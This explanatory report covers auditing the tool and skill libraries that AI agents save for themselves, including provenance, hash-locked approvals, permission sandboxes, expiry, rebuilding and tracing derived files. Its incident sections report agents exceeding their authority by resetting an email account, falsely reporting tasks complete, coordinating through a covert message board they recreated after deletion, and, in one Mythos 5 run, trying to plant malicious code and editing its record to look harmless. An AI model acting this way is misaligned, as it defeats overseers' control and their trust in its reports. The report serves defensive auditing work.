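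There is little public sign that people are doing this work. Xiong and Zhang found that 78 per cent of the skills on ClawHub had no stars or comments, though some people may have read a skill carefully without leaving either. Of the skills whose text they could process, 85 per cent mentioned something that might need special access, such as running commands or using the network. Their detector counted even a web address, so these skills were not necessarily all risky. Still, an auditor can't narrow the search much by setting aside skills that mention no such access.

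Monthly commits to OpenClaw's own code also rose from 2,151 in December 2025 to 16,832 in May 2026, then fell to 7,124 in June. In March alone, contributors opened 16,859 pull requests (proposed changes for review). These counts don't show how much of the code agents wrote, but they show how much work reviewers of a popular agent project can face.

A company whose developers use agents to produce far more code may try to judge its quality by the revert rate, the share of accepted changes that someone later undoes. If the rate stays flat while output doubles, visible failures have probably not become more common per change, assuming people look for them as carefully as before, but the total number of failures has doubled.

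A flat rate is much weaker evidence about hidden faults, because people revert only what they notice. If φ is the share of changes that are faulty, and ρ is the share of those faults that people find and revert, then

revert rate = φρ

Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes a month, 4 per cent of them are faulty, and reviewers find half of the faults. The team reverts 20 changes, or 2 per cent, and 20 faults remain. The team then starts using agents and makes 2,000 changes a month, of which 8 per cent are faulty. The reviewers have less time for each change and find only a quarter of the faults. The team reverts 40 changes, which is still 2 per cent, but 120 faults remain, six times as many as before.

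These numbers are invented, but a low discovery rate is realistic. In the Linux re-review of the University of Minnesota's work, ordinary maintenance had caught only 25 of 63 faulty commits. Recent changes have also had less time to cause problems, and developers often fix a fault with a new commit instead of reverting the old one. The revert rate is almost useless for backdoors, because attackers design them to give people no reason to revert them.

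### Agents that can edit their own instructions

Some deployed agents can change more than their skills. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied six OpenClaw agents for two weeks in February 2026. Each agent had its own virtual machine, permanent storage, an email account and access to a chat server. Twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail.

An OpenClaw agent keeps its operating instructions, personality and notes about tools in text files that it can edit. The scaffold adds these files to the model's context on every turn, so in Mao and colleagues' terms, the retrieval gate is always open. A harmful skill does nothing until a task calls for it, but a harmful line in these files can affect everything the agent does next. An auditor with little time should therefore probably read them before any skill.

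In one case, a researcher who didn't own the agent asked it to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing that secret. The agent had no tool for deleting email, but the researcher kept pressing, and it eventually proposed resetting the whole email account. After the researcher approved this twice, the agent reset the account and lost access to its mail. A request from someone with no authority over the agent had disabled a tool that its owner might need in later sessions. The agent also hadn't properly verified that the secret was gone.

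A harmless instruction also caused repeated trouble. The researchers told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it kept answering messages it had already answered. They revised the instruction over several days to get it right, first having the agent invent its own way to track replies and finally limiting it to unread messages.

Shapira and colleagues also report that unsafe practices spread between agents, and that agents sometimes reported a task as complete when the files on the machine showed it was not. An auditor therefore has to check the files and not rely on the agent's report.

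The researchers deliberately gave the agents unrestricted use of the command line and ignored OpenClaw's security advice, including its warning against letting untrusted people talk to an agent directly. They wanted to show that certain failures can happen, and did not estimate how often they occur.

Similar failures have reached ordinary users through published skills. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) reports skills in circulation that change what an agent does in later sessions. ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy* warns that instructions written into an agent's memory file may remain after the user removes the skill that put them there, but it gives no count of such cases. If a skill turns out to be malicious, the safest response is to compare every instruction and memory file with a copy from before the skill was installed.

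### Files and accounts left for other agents

In August 2026, several organisations disclosed incidents in which agents left behind something that other agents used or could have used. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes two that are relevant to persistent artifacts.

The first involved the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. For weeks, they had used an internal store of software packages as a message board to share login details, attack code and assignments.

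OpenAI rebuilt the system, cancelled the stolen login details and deleted the board, but the agents recreated the board by another method and kept working together. Deleting the files had not removed whatever led the agents to write them. The incident also shows that a list of an agent's saved tools can be incomplete even if the folder meant for them is in order, so an audit has to include every place where the agent can write and another agent can read.

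The other incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. The institute identified 19 actions outside the intended scope of the test, spread across 10 of 122 test runs with seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Some of the actions left accounts and materials online that later agents could reuse. This is a weaker example of reuse than the OpenAI case, where other agents did use what they found.

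The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters to test the models' full abilities. Some of its prompts also contained mistakes, and it had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran. The figures are therefore not an estimate of how often agents do this in ordinary use. They are still a reason to check for leftovers after a test, because an agent in the next run may start with them.

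People also keep libraries for agents they use to do harm. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) describes an operator who directed more than ten AI models in operations involving government systems in Taiwan and universities in Thailand. Reusable instructions carried procedures and details about targets from one campaign to the next. This presumably left the operator less to work out each time, the same kind of gain that the capability tests measured on office and programming tasks.

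### Agents hiding functions in their own libraries

None of these cases shows an agent deliberately hiding a function in its own reusable library. The closest case is a run at the AI Security Institute in which an agent using Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a real open-source project. The human maintainer rejected it. When challenged, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The run is evidence that an agent can try to place harmful code where it will last and can tamper with the record of what it did. But the code was meant for somebody else's project, and the agent was working on a cybersecurity task with its filters off.

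The lack of a known case is weak evidence that there are none, because these investigations were not designed to find one. The registry studies looked at skills that people had chosen to publish. *Do Not Mention This to the User* explicitly excludes private repositories and companies' internal skills, which is where most of an agent's own tools would be. The reports on the August incidents started from unusual network traffic or a break-in, and a hidden function that had not yet run would have caused neither.

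Settling the question would require a large search. If 1 library in 10,000 contained such a function, auditors would need to examine about 30,000 libraries to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that did. They would still have to recognize the function and show that the agent had meant to hide it.

There may also have been little to find until recently. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied in February 2026 sometimes wrote small scripts to get past an obstacle, but they usually waited for a person to tell them what to do. Auditors will have more to inspect when agents write and revise hundreds of their own tools.

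## Ways to audit a growing library, and the evidence for each

Nobody can reread hundreds of agent-written tools every week, so an auditor needs ways to reduce the work. Most existing measures come from ordinary software security, where the main worry is that an outsider will tamper with a trustworthy author's code. Code from an untrusted agent is harder to audit because the author itself may be hiding something.

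### Signed records of origin

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry standard for provenance. A build platform, the service that turns source code into a finished package, writes and signs a statement giving the package's hash, source and build settings. SLSA recommends the format of in-toto, an open framework for recording the steps of making software. It also recommends putting a hash of the statement in a public log, such as the signing project Sigstore's Rekor, where nobody can change it later. Whoever receives the package checks that the signature comes from a platform they trust, that the package's hash matches the file, and that the source and settings are as expected.

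In an agent's library, the scaffold could act as the build platform, signing a statement that links each file's hash to the session, model and inputs that produced it. At SLSA's level 3, the highest for builds, the steps that the user controls can't access the signing key. Likewise, the agent must not be able to sign or edit statements about its own work.

Higher levels take more work to set up. But once a company has checked the platform, software can verify any number of files, so a larger library adds little work. The evidence that provenance helps comes mainly from past attacks. SLSA cites the attack on Codecov, in which someone used leaked credentials to put a malicious file where users would download it. A provenance check would have shown that the file didn't come from the expected source.

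Two attacks in 2026 show that malicious releases can pass such a check. On 9 September, somebody using a maintainer's account released a malicious version of an agent tool server on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, it was the latest version for about 36 minutes and carried valid provenance, which correctly identified the attacker's commit. SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm* describes a larger attack in August, when an attacker took over the account behind a popular library. The first malicious releases also had valid provenance, and the worm spread to more than 1,280 packages within hours.

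An agent allowed to save tools is in the same position as these attackers. If it writes a harmful tool, the provenance will accurately record where the tool came from, but not what it does. SLSA explicitly does not cover producers who intend harm.

The identity in the record must also be permanent. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) explains that npm let maintainers authorize a code repository to publish their package, but stored only the repository's name. If a maintainer later renamed or deleted the repository, anyone could claim the old name and publish the package with valid provenance. Nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw. A library that records its author only as "payroll-agent" has the same weakness if another agent can later take that name.

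### Reproducible builds

An earlier version of SLSA required builds to be reproducible, or a justification if they couldn't be. If a second party repeats the build and doesn't get an identical file, the first machine may have added something. This check requires running a second build and removing whatever makes the output vary. The evidence for it is cases like XZ, not a measured detection rate.

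This helps with compiled tools and packaged archives, but most of an agent's library is scripts and text, which have no build step. The more important step, from the user's request to the script, isn't reproducible in this sense, because a model given the same request twice will often write two different scripts. A difference between them is therefore no sign of tampering. For compiled tools, the auditor may also need diverse double-compiling to rule out a backdoor in the compiler.

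### Approvals that lapse when something changes

An approval should cover exact content, so the approval record needs a hash. For a tool s, the hash could cover

k(s) = H(files of s, k of every tool that s calls, exact versions of outside packages, permissions, model)

where H is the hash function. The model belongs in the list only for text skills. Before a tool runs, the scaffold recomputes k(s) and refuses to run the tool if the result differs from the approved value. (If two tools call each other, the scaffold has to hash them as a group.)

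Including the tools that s calls prevents an agent from changing an approved tool indirectly. For example, if the office agent's conversion script calls a helper that reads dates, and the agent edits that helper, the script's approval lapses even though its own files haven't changed.

Computing hashes takes almost no computation, but the new reviews can take a lot of work. If forty tools call the date helper, one edit to the helper voids its approval and theirs, 41 in total. The auditor could read the change to the helper closely and only rerun the forty callers' tests. This is a weaker check, but probably reasonable if the helper's permissions haven't changed.

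Outside packages add to the auditing work. According to Help Net Security, the security company Bloom estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical machine and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting dependencies.

No experiment has measured how much harm this measure prevents, but its main effect is hardly in doubt, because a changed file gives a different hash. It would have voided approval of the skills that turned malicious on skills.sh in July, and an agent restricted to an approved version of the npm tool server wouldn't have run the malicious version. However, a voided approval only leads to another review, and the reviewer can still miss the harmful change.

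### Permission lists and sandboxes

Each tool can have a list of permissions, such as which folders it may read, where it may write and which addresses it may contact. A sandbox then blocks everything else. The list for the office agent's conversion script would allow it to read one spreadsheet and write one table, so the sandbox would block the copy to the shared folder.

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) argues that a signed list also exposes a malicious insider, who has to declare exactly the capabilities the harmful skill needs. The argument is weaker when a harmless purpose needs the same capabilities. The uploader in the three-helper example needs to read the logs and contact an outside firm for legitimate work, so its list would look normal.

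The same paper also bounds how much a tool can leak through the calls it is allowed to make. If D is the set of permitted calls that an observer could tell apart, one call carries at most

log2(|D| + 1) bits

A tool that can only choose among 1,023 fixed messages can leak at most 10 bits per call, so it would need at least 13 calls to send a 128-bit key. If the tool can send free text, the number of possible messages is so large that the bound gives no useful protection.

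Permission lists take work to write, and a strict list blocks some harmless work. An agent that can choose its own permissions may also request far more than it needs. Claims about how per-tool lists affect harm still rest mostly on argument. The closest measurement is the drop in carryover harm that Mao and colleagues found with SecureClaw's fixed rules. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) presents a tool that analyses skills before use, but leaves to future work both enforcing permissions while skills run and addressing the harm that skills can do together.

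Labels on data could deal with some of those combinations. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) adapts the Bell–LaPadula model, a classic security scheme with clearances like those Denning describes.

### Cumulative review and expiry

In a cumulative review, the auditor keeps a copy of the last trusted library where the agent can't change it. On a fixed date, or after a fixed number of changes, the auditor compares the current library with that copy and runs the tools together. If the agent has rewritten a date-handling function ten times, the auditor reads the net change once. The company can schedule the review for the same day as any capability test its re-evaluation rules require.

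The evidence is mixed. Lily did well with whole releases, but language-model reviewers did worse with a long series of changes. So a reviewer who reads everything at once needs a method, such as tracking marked data through the whole library.

Expiry reduces the number of tools to review. The scaffold removes any tool that hasn't been used for, say, three months, and keeps a copy that agents can't load. This gets rid of forgotten tools that might later complete a harmful combination, but it doesn't remove a harmful tool that is used every day. An untrusted agent could also stop a tool from expiring by calling it for no reason, so only uses that a task required should count.

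Approvals can also expire. After the npm flaw was discovered, GitHub, which owns npm, made permissions to publish expire after 48 hours if the maintainer hadn't successfully used them.

There is no direct test of removing tools after a period of disuse. The closest evidence is on SafeEvolve's retirement of harmful or risky skills, which seemed to make the agent complete many fewer tasks. Removing unused tools should reduce task completion less, except on rare jobs. For example, a three-month limit would delete a script for the annual accounts before its next use.

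### Rewriting a tool from its specification

If an auditor can't tell whether a tool is safe, a trusted person or model can write a replacement from a description of what the tool should do, without seeing the old code. The new author has no reason to add behavior that the description doesn't mention, so the replacement leaves out any backdoor in the old tool, even one that nobody found.

This works only if the specification and the tests are trustworthy. If the untrusted agent wrote the specification for the conversion script and included the sentence "archive each table in the shared folder", the trusted author will rebuild the leak. Likewise, if a test fails unless a second copy of the table exists, the trusted author will probably add the copy to make it pass. Someone the company trusts therefore has to write both the specification and the tests, or read the agent's versions line by line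 and ask what each requirement is for.

Rebuilding also doesn't fix harmful combinations. Faithful new versions of the three office helpers would leak the password just as before.

Rebuilding a tool from its specification takes work, and the new version may lose useful behavior that the specification left out. For example, if a supplier's spreadsheets use two date formats, the old script may handle both because the agent hit an error months ago and fixed it. The auditor can run both versions on the same inputs and check every difference, since each one is either useful behavior that the new version lost or something the old tool shouldn't have been doing. This comparison will usually miss a backdoor with a rare trigger, but if the rebuild was sound, deleting the old tool removes the backdoor anyway. A trusted model that is weaker than the agent may be unable to rebuild the hardest tools.

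The benefit of rebuilding has been argued for but not yet measured. Yang and colleagues evaluated repair, which keeps most of the old code, in EVOLVE, the system that writes its own safety checks. With GPT-4o, auditing and repair reduced the share of financial-task checks that a model judged vulnerable from 15.9 to 1.9 per cent. Those faults were accidental, and a repair can leave a deliberate one in place if the auditor doesn't recognize it.

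### Keep the library or start afresh

A company could avoid most of these measures by wiping all of the agent's saved work after each task. SLSA takes this approach to software builds at level 3, where every build must start in a fresh environment and no build may be able to put false entries into a cache that another uses. A poisoned cache helped attackers publish 84 malicious versions of packages from TanStack, a JavaScript package family, in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026).

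Lin and colleagues provide the best argument for applying this to agents, although they themselves call for better security for self-evolving agents. If an outsider's hidden instructions mislead an ordinary agent, a reset restores it to its original state. An agent that saves tools can keep the damage after a reset, and its tools come with no outside audit trail. Deleting the tools also lets an auditor remove a backdoor without having to recognize it.

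On the other side, Jiang and colleagues complain that an agent without skills approaches its hundred-and-first bug of one kind as if it were new. They also argue that a skill verified in several settings is more reliable than a plan made up on the spot, much as a tested library function is more reliable than fresh code. This argument applies to safety as well, because an agent that deletes its tools has to write new code for the next task, and that code is unreviewed too. If a job comes up fifty times, reusing one well-checked script may be safer than writing a new one each time that nobody reads.

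Mao and colleagues' experiment included agents whose library never changed, so it gives an idea of what is lost in a reset. The table shows scores from the study's second judge for the new session of harmless tasks, with 75 runs per row.

| Agent | Library updates | Completed the task | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | None | 26.7% | 0% |
| Claude Code | SkillOpt | 45.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Code | AutoSkill | 65.3% | 18.7% |
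| OpenClaw | None | 24.0% | 0% |
| OpenClaw | SkillOpt | 33.3% | 0% |
| OpenClaw | AutoSkill | 68.0% | 17.3% |

Without a growing library, both agents completed less than half as many tasks as with AutoSkill, but caused no harm. SkillOpt kept part of the benefit with one harmful run in 150, so a library can be useful without causing much harm. However, SkillOpt's gain for OpenClaw was seven tasks, which could be chance.

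These figures probably overstate both the usefulness and the danger of a library, because the final tasks closely resembled the earlier ones and half of the earlier tasks were harmful requests. Public skills helped Claude far less on unfamiliar command-line tasks. Yang and colleagues also found a small benefit from keeping tools. On average, their system reused an existing check more than half the time, but when they removed the part that finds and merges old checks, the system's F1 score (which combines missed dangers and false alarms) fell only from 0.91 to 0.89.

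The repeated work may be cheap. At SkillEvolver's $3.92 per task, recreating a skill every week would cost about $200 a year, less than many companies would pay for a few hours of a security reviewer's time.

A reset has to cover every place where an agent can leave something, as OpenAI's experience with its agents' message board showed. It also can't be applied to a coding agent's main output, because the company needs to keep the code. For tools, a company can reset to the last approved library instead of an empty one. The agent can write any files during a task, but only those that pass review are kept. This preserves most of the benefit of reusing tools where the same jobs recur, and tools that nobody has time to check are deleted instead of used.

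### The workload for a library of 200 tools

Suppose a library has 200 tools and the agent adds 10 a week. An auditor who wants to check every pair of tools for harmful combinations starts with

200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs

The 10 new tools form 2,000 pairs with the 200 old ones and 45 pairs among themselves, so the first week adds 2,045 pairs. If we assume the agent also changes 10 old tools a week, their pairs with other old tools need rechecking, which brings the week's total to 3,990. If tools never expire, the weekly load keeps growing, and in week 52 the new tools alone would add 7,145 pairs.

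Even this wouldn't catch the password leak, which takes three helpers. The original 200 tools form 1,313,400 sets of three.

Limiting each tool's permissions reduces what the auditor has to check, and it also covers longer chains. A leak needs one tool that can read confidential data and one that can send something outside, whatever comes between them. If a sandbox ensures that only 30 of the 200 tools are allowed to read confidential data and only another 20 are allowed to contact outside addresses, the auditor has 30 × 20 = 600 pairs to check for any chain of files and tools that connects the two. Software can do much of this checking by following the labels on shared folders.

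Suppose that 80 of the 200 tools have gone unused for three months and expire. From then on, 10 tools expire each week as 10 new ones arrive, so the library stays at 120 tools. The table is also based on three assumptions. Readers and senders make up the same shares of the smaller library as of the larger one. Each week's 10 new tools include two readers and one sender, as do the 10 that expire. Finally, 5 per cent of tools change each week, including two readers and one sender in the larger library and one of each in the smaller.

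| | No limits | Permissions | Expiry | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 200 | 200 | 120 | 120 |
| Pairs to check at the start | 19,900 | 600 | 7,140 | 216 |
| New tools in a week | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Changed tools in a week | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Pairs with a new tool | 2,045 | 72 | 1,145 | 40 |
| Pairs with a new or changed tool | 3,990 | 140 | 1,784 | 66 |

If each pair takes ten minutes, the first week's work falls from 665 hours to 11. Someone also has to read each of the 16 new or changed tools, and permissions don't reduce that work.

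Most of the saving comes from permissions, and depends on most tools needing neither kind of access. If 100 of the 200 tools could read confidential data and the other 100 could contact outside addresses, there would be 10,000 pairs to consider at the start. The calculation also covers only leaks, so the auditor has to choose different permissions to compare for other harms, such as tools that together change a salary.

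### Finding everything that came from a harmful tool

Suppose that by the time somebody notices the payroll in the shared folder, the office agent has edited a copy of the conversion script to handle invoices and written a monthly report tool that calls the invoice version. It has also read the script while writing a text skill that tells every agent to "save a copy of each table for checking". Searching for the original script's name might find none of these three artifacts.

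To find them all, the company needs a log that holds:

- a copy and a hash of every version of every saved file;
- the session, task, model and scaffold version that produced it, with the time from the logging system's own clock;
- everything the agent had read in that session before it wrote the file, including skills, web pages, messages and outside packages;
- every tool that ran, with the files it read and wrote;
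- every later session that loaded or ran the file, and every machine or agent that received a copy;
- every approval, with the exact hash, the permissions, the tests and the name of the reviewer.

The search starts with the harmful version's hash. It collects every file that copies that version, calls it, uses its output or comes from a session in which the agent had read it. It then repeats this for each file collected until it finds no new ones.

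This can include too many tools. If every tool influenced three others, four generations would contain 120 tools, more than half of the office library. The log should therefore record whether each file copies a tool, calls it, or was only written after an agent read it. The company can withdraw the copies and callers at once, then check the other files, starting with those that have the widest permissions.

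A provenance record that meets SLSA level 3 isn't enough to trace all derived files, because the standard treats a complete list of dependencies as best effort, and one missing entry can hide a whole branch of those files. The sandbox should record what the agent reads, rather than relying on the agent to report it.

The names and dates in a commit are also too easy to forge. SC Media's *IronWorm malware, similar to Shai-Hulud, hits 57 projects across 9 organizations* describes an attacker who backdated several commits and attributed some to Claude. GitHub's logs showed that a compromised human account had pushed them. A company can make its log harder to alter unnoticed by including the hash of each entry in the next one, so that changing an old entry breaks the chain. An agent that could rewrite the whole chain could still hide the change, so the company should regularly store the latest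 hash somewhere the agent can't write.

Withdrawing an artifact has to cover files outside the library too. Borecraft (2026), a small website and so a weak source, reports that the malware from the TanStack attack could run again when someone opened an affected project in Claude Code or another editor, even after removing the package. Withdrawal also has to cover sessions that are already running. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* proposes that if a signer loses the company's trust, a running session should drop that signer's skills at its next check instead of finishing with them, but notes that the method needs more work.

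Good logs can also show what doesn't need withdrawing. Grafana Labs' *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* describes how the software company gave outside investigators access to its logs three weeks after the attack reached it. They found no evidence of tampering in the production code it delivers to users. An agent's log must be kept much longer than three weeks, because tools derived from an earlier tool can still be in use years after the original has expired.

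A company can test its log in advance. One person creates a few harmless files that copy an ordinary tool, call it or paraphrase it in a text skill. A colleague who doesn't know about these files then tries to trace everything derived from the tool. Any file the colleague misses points to a gap in the log or in the search.
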